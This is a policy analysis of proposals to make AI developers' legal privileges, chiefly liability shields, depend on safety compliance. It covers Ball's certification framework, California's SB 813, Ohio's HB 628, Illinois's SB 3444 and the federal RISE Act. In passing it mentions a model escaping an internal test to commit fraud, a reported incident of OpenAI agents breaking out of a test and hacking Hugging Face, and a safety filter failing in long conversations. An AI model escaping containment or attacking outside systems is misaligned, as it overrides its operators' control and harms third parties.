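# Making Trade Secrets, Copyright and Liability Shields Depend on AI Safety Compliance

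## The four privileges and what it means to condition them

A legal privilege is an advantage the law gives a firm, such as an exclusive right, an immunity, or a limit on what a court can make it pay. A firm gets or keeps a conditional privilege only if it meets a stated requirement. In the last few years, US legislators and scholars have proposed conditional privileges for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A typical proposal would protect developers that meet a safety standard from certain lawsuits.

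The four privileges that matter most in this debate are trade secret protection, copyright in what AI systems produce, the immunity that Section 230, a US statute, gives online services, and safe harbors from lawsuits. A government can threaten to take away only the privileges a company already has. AI companies have trade secret protection and rely on it heavily, but they have little copyright in AI outputs, an uncertain claim to Section 230 immunity, and no general shield against lawsuits over harm.

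### What AI companies have now

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register it, and almost any kind of information can qualify. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) gives model weights, training datasets and purely mathematical concepts as examples.

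Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. US law protects them mainly as trade secrets because copyright and patents fit them poorly, as *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, but progress in AI comes mostly from better data, more computing power, management and know-how. *How to protect an AI trained model* (Dreyfus, 2026), a law firm's guide to the European position, likewise assigns copyright to the code, patents to some technical applications, and trade secrecy to the weights.

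Even a firm that could get a patent may not want one. A patent application can become public within 18 months, as the intellectual property blog Written Description (2025) points out, whereas a secret can last as long as the firm keeps it. Secrecy also covers things no patent office would accept. Wright, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, mentions knowledge of which approaches failed. That knowledge must be worth a lot to a competitor about to pay for an expensive training run.

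This protection has gaps. It works only against a rival who gets the information by "improper means", which Mondaq's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* defines as acts such as theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Publication also ends the right permanently. Musser adds that AI is unusually easy to reverse engineer, because someone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can train a smaller model to imitate it at far lower cost. So developers have a strong commercial reason to resist public disclosure rules, even if they have nothing to hide. They have much less reason to resist a rule that requires them to show the same documents to a regulator who keeps them confidential.

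Unlike the other privileges, copyright in AI outputs is one that AI companies mostly lack. Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to copy and sell an original work, but the US Copyright Office has taken the position that AI outputs do not qualify because they have no human author. The loss to developers is probably indirect, since a film studio will pay less for a tool if anyone may copy its output. Trade secrecy fills part of the gap because it needs no human author, as Moreno (2025) notes in *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works*. It can protect an AI-designed manufacturing process, but not a film, which earns money only once people have seen it.

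Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars most lawsuits that treat an online service as the publisher of content somebody else supplied. This protection is very valuable to companies that host other people's posts, and some AI developers also run social networks. Whether it covers text generated by a chatbot is unsettled, and some legislators want to act before the courts decide. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would classify AI systems as products, which Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* interprets as ruling out the Section 230 argument. Section 230 contains no AI safety requirement, so a firm keeps whatever immunity it has regardless of its safety practices.

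A safe harbor is a rule that protects a firm from liability if the firm has taken specified steps, so it is conditional by definition. The United States has no general safe harbor for harm done by AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that Congress should not create one (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

The federal government has since moved slightly in the other direction. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report security incidents. In November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The fullest account of the November advice is on a software vendor's news page, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability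 to Boost Incident Reporting*, though Newsroom America lists a think tank's update on what appear to be the same recommendations. The liability limit is a small conditional privilege, because it concerns only how agencies use their own powers and private victims can sue as before.

### What a shield removes

The value of a liability shield depends on the lawsuits it would stop. Most of these are tort claims, in which people seek money from whoever wrongfully injured them. In the US, tort law is mainly state law. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that tort law will largely govern frontier AI development while direct regulation of foundation models stays weak.

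The most general tort is negligence. A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts judge this by looking at how foreseeable the risk was, how bad the harm could be, and how much the missing safeguard would have cost, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) sets out. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the accident P multiplied by the loss L:

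B < P × L

Suppose that a developer faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, and that a $2 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the safeguard is negligent, and a developer that expects to pay for the accident will buy the safeguard. If the developer has complete and unconditional immunity, the expected loss is the same, but the developer no longer bears it. Reputation aside, it has no financial reason to spend the $2 million.

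Product liability depends more on the thing sold than on the seller's conduct. A claimant may argue that the design was defective and that a reasonable alternative existed, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Liability is sometimes strict, meaning the maker is liable however careful it was. These rules are difficult to apply to AI because US courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, as Haykel (2025) observes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. This may be changing. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The court let her product liability claim proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that judges are starting to treat AI systems as products.

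Nobody knows exactly how much liability a shield would remove. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays for harm by rogue AI agents or how careful a developer must be. A model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized an agent and the user who gave it a task might each bear some of the responsibility. Given this uncertainty, a developer that fears one ruinous verdict might accept demanding conditions in exchange for protection, but one that expects to win its cases anyway will not accept much.

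The tort system that a shield would displace also does not work smoothly. Ball (2025), whose *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* contains the most detailed scholarly proposal for a shield, points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce precedents to guide others. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries, about 85% of the money reaches victims.

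### Stronger and weaker protection

"Safe harbor" describes a bargain and leaves open how much protection the firm gets out of it. There are four main possibilities, from strongest to weakest:

| Form of protection | Effect on a lawsuit | What the firm still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars this type of claim completely | Little beyond the cost of having the case dismissed |
| Liability cap | Sets a maximum sum for an accident | Everything up to the cap |
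| Affirmative defense | Defeats the claim if the firm raises the defense and proves it | A trial, and full damages if its proof fails |
| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court assume something, such as reasonable care, until the claimant disproves it | Full damages if the claimant's evidence is good enough |

This ranking reflects how far a firm can rely on each protection before it knows how a trial will go. It holds best for very large accidents and can change for small claims. A $100 million cap doesn't help a firm facing a $5 million lawsuit, but an affirmative defense could save it the full $5 million.

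The level of a cap matters as much as its existence. Suppose the developer in the $2 million safeguard example has its liability capped at $100 million. A 1% chance of paying $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million, so taking the risk is cheaper than buying the safeguard. A cap of $500 million would raise the expected cost to $5 million, and the safeguard would be worth buying again.

Legislators can also combine the forms. Ball prefers a full safe harbor but suggests that it might apply only below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Ball also considers offering only the presumption, for all claims, but concedes that some companies might then decline to join. In any scheme of this sort, a government that offers a weaker reward can ask for less in return.

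### The condition

Ball's proposal spells out the condition in detail. A government commission licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers may opt in, and the body they choose audits them once a year. Certified developers receive protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. The private body can revoke this protection for non-compliance. The protection does not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers.

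One design choice for any conditional privilege is whether a firm earns it by complying or loses it for a breach. The choice determines who has to act. A firm that must earn the privilege, as in Ball's scheme, is unprotected until it complies, while a firm that can only lose it stays protected until somebody discovers a breach and acts on it. Withdrawing a privilege also raises a legal problem if the privilege counts as property, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be such property.

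The law also needs a test for compliance, which might require a developer to publish safety documents, follow a technical standard, pass an outside audit, or avoid causing harm. Publication is the easiest to check but gives the least assurance. If the law doesn't require the $2 million safeguard, a developer with a full shield can publish its documents, skip the safeguard and keep its protection. A standard or an audit does better if it covers the right safeguards, but someone has to know what those are, and AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified independent auditors. A harm-based test doesn't require a list of safeguards, but if the shield disappears whenever serious harm occurs, it can't protect developers from lawsuits over that harm.

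Who decides whether a firm has passed also matters. A court usually decides after an accident, with the victim present and often with little technical knowledge. A regulator or a private certifier can decide beforehand. California's SB 813, a bill to protect certified AI developers, relied on private certifiers that later drafts called independent verification organizations. Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a lax certifier's license, every developer that the certifier covered loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball accepts that this is a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

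Loss of protection can be discretionary or automatic, and Ball's scheme includes both. A certifier can choose whether to revoke a client's protection, but if the certifier loses its own license, its clients lose their protection automatically. Discretion makes it possible to excuse honest mistakes, but it also lets a regulator avoid imposing a penalty, particularly when the penalty would expose a large company to unlimited damages.

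### The main positions

Supporters of exchanging a liability shield for compliance think lawsuits are a poor way to govern the development of a general-purpose technology. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball argues that AI developers likewise should not have to answer for everything people do with machine intelligence. Since intelligence underlies all human action, almost any misuse would count as foreseeable. Certification would also apply before harm occurs, and technical experts would write its standards, whereas lawsuits leave the standards to judges and juries.

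Opponents of any shield compare frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which stay dangerous even when handled carefully. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes this comparison in summarizing a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The strongest argument for the bill is that victims can hardly prove negligence when the developer keeps the relevant design and safety decisions secret. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a milder bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

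The two camps are closer on some cases than their comparisons suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Bessent called this the responsibility of OpenAI's management (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Ball's shield would probably not have covered it either, because no customer misused anything. The camps mainly disagree about cases where a customer does misuse AI, and the federal government has taken both sides on these. Under an earlier federal policy framework, which The Fulcrum summarizes, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

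Bessent told Congress that the labs were asking for a liability exemption in return for slowing down. But the request Bracken describes, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, was for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That sounds more like relief from antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell one another, than protection from victims' claims. OpenAI, however, did back an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI.

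Another position is that secrecy should give way when outsiders cannot check a model's safety without information that the developer keeps secret. Congress considered a narrow version of this in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, which would have ended trade secret claims over algorithms in criminal proceedings. Musser is sympathetic but warns that detailed disclosure rules could raise constitutional problems. The government could lower that risk by requiring developers to disclose information to it in exchange for a benefit, such as a license to operate a model, and by refusing to promise that the information will stay secret. Musser also doubts that disclosure is always the right remedy, since a regulator can set a numerical performance standard without publishing anything.

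Finally, a government can leave the privileges alone and fine companies that break ordinary regulations. New York's RAISE Act, as drafted in mid-2025, required written safety protocols and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content properly (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have gone further, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Fines are appealing because the state can set their size directly and leave the victim's right to sue intact. But the government must still choose a test for compliance. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre",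 in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety, and a developer can do that as easily to avoid a fine as to earn a liability shield.

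## California's SB 813: legal protection for certified AI developers

California's SB 813 began as a version of Ball's proposal to protect AI developers from lawsuits if a private body certifies them. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for private certification of AI, sponsored the bill, and Ball was a fellow there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, but the legislature had removed the protection months earlier. A developer that passes an audit under the law gets no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption in its favor.

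CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions, starting with a February 2025 text about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, replaced that text with an AI bill in March 2025. The later versions differ most in how a certificate or audit would affect a lawsuit:

| Version | Who approves the certifiers | Effect in court |
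|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

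### Which lawsuits Ball's framework would block

Ball's shield covers only tort claims over users' misuse of a model. Developers can still be sued over their own use of their models, or by, for example, a visitor injured at their offices. They can also be sued under any statute, such as a civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball also excludes self-driving cars, robots and drones from the scheme because, in Ball's view, existing law is reasonably suited to them.

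One argument for blocking misuse claims is that by the 1980s, uncertainty about tort liability had made insurance unaffordable or unobtainable for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and many others. Ball also expects misuse claims to fall hardest on developers that publish their model weights. A company that keeps its weights private can always add safeguards that an open developer cannot, so a court comparing the two might find the open developer careless whatever it did. This argument is weaker than the first, because if publishing weights makes misuse harder to prevent, higher liability for open developers reflects a higher risk.

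Ball's fallback version would give developers a full shield only for accidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Somebody would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit that would normally establish it, and Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do this. In an accident close to the threshold, this estimate could decide whether the victims can sue at all, so the two sides would probably fight over it as hard as they would have fought over the case. The other fallback, a presumption of reasonable care for all claims, avoids this problem because every case can go to court.

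A developer could lose the full shield in several ways, but only proof that it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would clearly help someone who has already been hurt. Ball does not say whether revoking a certificate or a certifier's license would allow claims over accidents that happened before the revocation.

### From immunity to a presumption

The March 2025 version of SB 813 went much further than Ball's proposal. The Attorney General would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three-year terms. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim with an affirmative defense by proving that the AI system had a valid certificate when the injury happened. The defendant did not have to prove that it had been careful. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the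 bill's first hearing, therefore describes the protection as near-total immunity.

The defense applied to more than misuse, and it covered companies that used a certified system as well as the company that built it. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue the company or the developer. This example is a strong argument against the bill but not against Ball's framework, which does not cover self-driving cars.

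The committee also found that the bill would discourage companies that use certified systems from looking for dangers. These companies would be liable only for intentional misconduct, and anything they found could later help to prove intent. Certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than their certifier required.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary if the certifiers did their job well and harmful if they did not. Courts can already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of reasonable care. If the standard is bad, the defense would still take away the victim's claim. Ball would answer that if compliance is only evidence, a jury with no technical expertise still decides the case, which leaves the uncertainty a shield is supposed to remove. The strength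 of that answer depends on the quality of the certifiers. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the legislature to drop the shield and regulate AI developers as it does makers of other products that can cause substantial harm.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The new version protected only developers. Under the wording quoted in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care until the claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption.

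The presumption was probably worth very little. Someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and the same evidence could overcome the presumption. In a strict liability claim the presumption would not help, because a developer can be liable even if it was careful. A certificate might have impressed a jury, but a developer could have shown it to the jury without the bill.

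The Appropriations Committee warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts and to the state's Department of Justice, which would have to vet the certifiers. It held the bill on May 23, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists no further action until January 2026.

### The law California passed

When the bill came back in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the change. The presumption was plausibly dropped because it had few defenders. The list of opponents still included the consumer lawyers, along with trade associations whose members the presumption would have protected.

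Without legal protection, the remaining reward for certified developers was credibility. Fathom now compared the certifiers, renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs), to the system behind LEED, a green-building certificate that is valuable mainly because buyers and tenants trust it. The Judiciary Committee had already suggested that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be incentive enough, and Ball thinks a certified reputation could matter far more to AI companies than an ordinary government fine. But this incentive works best on developers that sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, and a company with no such customers can ignore it.

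In June 2026 McNerney added two levels of state safety standards to SB 813, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it. In late August he removed both levels, along with the commission that would have written them. The Assembly passed the reduced bill 67 to 6.

The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has one provision about how an audit affects a lawsuit over harm. If someone has carried out an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision first appeared among amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes to feedback from interested groups. A court can consider the audit, but the victim can still win. Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that courts could already do something close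 to this, and by July 2026 the group was no longer on the list of registered opponents.

The provision does not limit this evidence to the defense, so a claimant could presumably point to an audit that found a problem the developer then failed to fix. Under the law, failure to comply with a standard does not create liability by itself, and developers can operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit.

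The provision may not matter for some time. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, but the law does not specify who makes the final choice or how a court should decide whether a standard applies to the AI system at issue.

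### Would developers choose the most lenient certifier?

The Judiciary Committee's most general objection to private certification was that it could start a race to the bottom. Certifiers compete for clients and can attract them most easily by requiring less. A liability shield makes this worse because a developer gets the same protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one.

Ball's other reasons for wanting certifiers to compete are that competition should keep costs down, allow experiments with new oversight methods, and let certifiers specialize, for example in open models or in startups that build on other companies' models. Ball takes much of this from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. To prevent a race to the bottom, the commission would review each certifier periodically. Ball also relies on the threat that all of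 a lax certifier's clients would lose their shield together, which is meant to discourage even developers with safe models from choosing a lenient certifier.

The threat works only if revocation is likely enough and would leave A unprotected for long enough. Suppose a strict certifier costs A $5 million a year more than a lenient one, and A would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims without a shield. If revocation would leave A unprotected for a full year, A will prefer the strict certifier only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 25%, since 25% of $20 million is $5 million. If A can get a certificate from another certifier within two months, it risks only about $3.3 million in claims, so the lenient certifier is cheaper even if revocation is certain.

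Ball does not propose a waiting period before a developer can join another certifier. A long one would make the threat of revoking a certifier's license more frightening, but it would also hurt innocent clients more, so the commission would be more reluctant to revoke. The commission would also be more reluctant to revoke a large certifier's license, because if that certifier covered most of the leading developers, much of the industry would be exposed to lawsuits at once. Developers might therefore feel safest with whichever certifier has the most large clients, whether or not it is strict. Ball gives no example of a market in which penalizing all of a certifier's clients has kept certifiers honest.

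As first written, SB 813 had a weaker version of the safeguard. The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if, for example, a system it had certified caused significant harm. But the defense depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury. Under that wording, people hurt in the accident that led to the revocation still could not have sued.

There might also have been too few certifiers for revocation to be a realistic threat. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, and that it was one of them. With only one certifier, developers could not shop around, but the state could not revoke its designation without shutting down the whole scheme. Fathom was also in an awkward position because it was asking the legislature to create a market in which it hoped to operate.

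Other safeguards deal with the certifier's own incentives. Ball suggests making staff sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. The May 2025 version of SB 813 required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules and make certifiers report their revenue. The enacted law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a market rate but forbids payment that depends on the result. This prevents the crudest form of corruption, but an auditor paid by its client usually still wants the client to hire it again the next year.

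A lenient IVO in California can do less harm because its audits don't shield developers from liability. Its clients gain an undeserved reputation and some evidence to show a court, but the people they injure can still challenge that evidence and recover damages.

### The response from industry

Trade associations opposed SB 813 even when it offered their members near-total protection. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm", and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to use established international standards organizations instead of creating new ones. These groups represent thousands of companies that would have had to deal with the scheme, and only a few of those are frontier developers, which had the most to gain from a shield. Still, the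 groups' opposition suggests that a shield doesn't win companies' support if they distrust the people who decide which companies qualify.

Industry groups still objected after the shield was removed. In January 2026, TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. In August, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards but still opposed the bill. Its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), argues that AI auditing is too immature for the state to start approving auditors. Applicants to become auditors do not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. State approval could therefore lend authority to auditors of very different quality.

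The letter's main legal objection is that the audits may not stay voluntary in practice. Once the law makes an audit relevant in court, companies may feel they have to buy one in case they are sued. The alliance wanted the law to state that going without an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The enacted text protects developers that fail to comply with a standard but has no equivalent sentence for those that were never audited. Supporters of audits might welcome this pressure to get audited, since it takes nothing away from victims.

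### Other states

Fathom also promoted IVOs outside California, and Ohio's House Bill 628 comes closest to the original bargain. *H.B. 628* (Maisva, 2026), the state's official analysis, describes a system in which the Attorney General licenses IVOs to verify that AI systems adequately reduce particular risks. If a verified system causes the kind of injury the IVO was licensed to check for, a court must presume the defendant is not liable.

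This presumption is far stronger than the one California considered. To overcome it, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. They must show that the defendant caused the injury by behaving recklessly or worse, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks from it, or violating the IVO's conditions or instructions. Negligence alone is not enough, so for most accidents the presumption works like immunity for developers that meet their obligations to the IVO.

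Ohio's bill is also stricter with certifiers. The Attorney General must revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, but may first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem if the public interest requires it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be strict, though it could also discourage them from verifying the riskiest systems.

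The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) records that Fathom and Hadfield both testified for the bill in March 2026 and lists it as still in committee. Even if it passes, the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

Lawmakers in two other states passed weaker measures on independent verification. Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 requiring a state commission to evaluate a possible IVO framework. Fathom also announced that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. Neither announcement mentions protection from lawsuits.

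Some legislators have moved to require audits instead of rewarding developers for accepting them. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. A federal discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits by licensed IVOs twice a year. The committee mentions no liability shield in either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Their support weakens the case for offering immunity to get the leading developers to cooperate, although a company that accepts an audit its large competitors must also undergo may still refuse to volunteer for one alone.

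## Illinois SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act: a shield for publishing safety documents

Under the first versions of SB 813, a developer had to satisfy a private certifier to get protection from lawsuits. Two other bills would protect developers that publish documents about their models, with no outside approval required. Illinois's SB 3444, from State Senator Bill Cunningham, covers catastrophes. The federal RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, covers AI mistakes in the work of doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. Neither bill got out of committee. OpenAI supported SB 3444 for a time, but Illinois passed a very different law.

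### What each bill protects, and at what price

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. It would free them from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

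A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of two ways. Either the model causes or materially enables the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore not apply if an AI system blacked out a city through an innocent mistake, however much damage the blackout did.

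In return, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol summarizes, at a high level, matters such as how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does to prevent them and how it protects its model weights. Nobody has to approve the protocol, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys itself, but a developer that stops monitoring the day after release keeps its shield. A developer can also skip both documents for a new model if it reasonably foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

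A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that lets a US federal agency evaluate its models. The bill accepts compliance with another state's similar framework too, but a conditional privilege changes a firm's behavior only if it requires something the firm would not otherwise do. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to write and follow safety frameworks, so a developer that obeyed it might have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

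The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would require more disclosure in exchange for a different kind of protection. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. "Errors" include false or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity would cover much of what a court would call negligence.

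To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep them available. The model card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer evaluated the product, and the product's performance and limitations. It must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is a weak standard if the peers are careless. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its outputs during training. The developer must also tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failures.

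The RISE Act restricts redactions more than SB 3444 does. SB 3444 lets a developer redact its documents as necessary to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security, without explaining why. The RISE Act lets a developer redact its model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and the developer must justify each redaction in writing. A developer would therefore have to give up some trade secret protection to gain immunity under the RISE Act.

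The RISE Act's immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use of the product outside professional work. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later injuries that the missing update caused.

### One safeguard failure under both bills

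Suppose a developer has a filter meant to block advice on weapons and catch dangerous medical errors. The developer promises in its published protocol to test the filter on short conversations, then does so and reports the results accurately. It also publishes everything the RISE Act requires. But the filter stops working in long conversations, which the developer never tested, although the test would have been inexpensive and a careful developer would have run it.

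An attacker then uses the model to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people. Separately, doctors use the model to work out drug doses, and its mistakes seriously injure 150 patients.

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent attack | Families can sue the attacker, but not the developer for negligence | Families can sue the developer, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client |
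| Wrong drug doses | Patients can sue the developer, because the harm involved no weapon or autonomous crime | Patients can sue their doctors, but not the developer for negligence |

The bills hardly overlap, and in this example each one blocks the claims that the other leaves alone.

Under SB 3444, the protocol's weakness does not matter because the developer published and followed it. The families could try to prove recklessness, but they would need evidence that the developer knew the filter might fail. The attacker almost certainly could not pay the damages a court could award. If the families could have won $5 million for each death, the shield costs them $750 million. If the attack happened outside Illinois, a court might still apply the law of a state with no shield. The families could also sue a company that had built a product on the model, provided that company had itself been careless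 and had never trained a frontier model.

The size threshold perversely shields developers only when the harm is large. If the attack had killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, it would not have been a critical harm, and the developer could have owed $495 million, whereas with one more victim it would owe nothing. Developers would have a reason to argue in court that an attack was worse than the victims said. Ball's fallback proposal instead gives developers a full shield only for smaller accidents and leaves them more exposed for larger ones. That makes much more sense if the point of liability is to make developers spend money on preventing catastrophes.

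Under the RISE Act, whether the injured patients are compensated depends on whether their doctors were negligent. A doctor who should have noticed that a dose was wrong is liable for malpractice. But if a competent doctor would have trusted the model, the patient's doctor was not negligent, and the patient may get nothing from anyone.

The duty to update helps only some later patients. If the developer discovers the problem on March 1, it has until March 31 to revise its documents. If it misses that deadline, a patient injured on April 10 can rely on the missing update, provided a warning would have prevented the injury, but a patient injured on March 20 cannot. A developer that knew its product was injuring patients and stayed silent for the whole month might lose its immunity sooner, because a court could call that reckless.

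### Is publication worth a shield?

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues for the RISE Act in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). She says that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences in state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professional work. The bill would replace these state rules with one predictable rule and give professionals the information they need to decide when to trust a tool.

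This argument works better for the RISE Act than for SB 3444. A doctor can read a model card, check an output and buy malpractice insurance, but the victims of a nerve agent attack never chose to use the model and could not have protected themselves by reading its documentation. An Illinois shield also cannot create one predictable rule, because it would not change liability law in other states. Even in Illinois, a developer would not know in advance whether an accident would be large enough to qualify for the shield, and it might still have to defend against claims of recklessness.

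There is little evidence on how liability affects investment. Lummis gives no figures, and investors have put enormous sums into AI without a shield. In May 2026, Anthropic was reportedly about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer. Liability might still deter small companies from building medical or legal tools, which fundraising by one of the largest developers would not show.

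Critics of SB 3444 mostly objected that it required too little of developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that existing law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.
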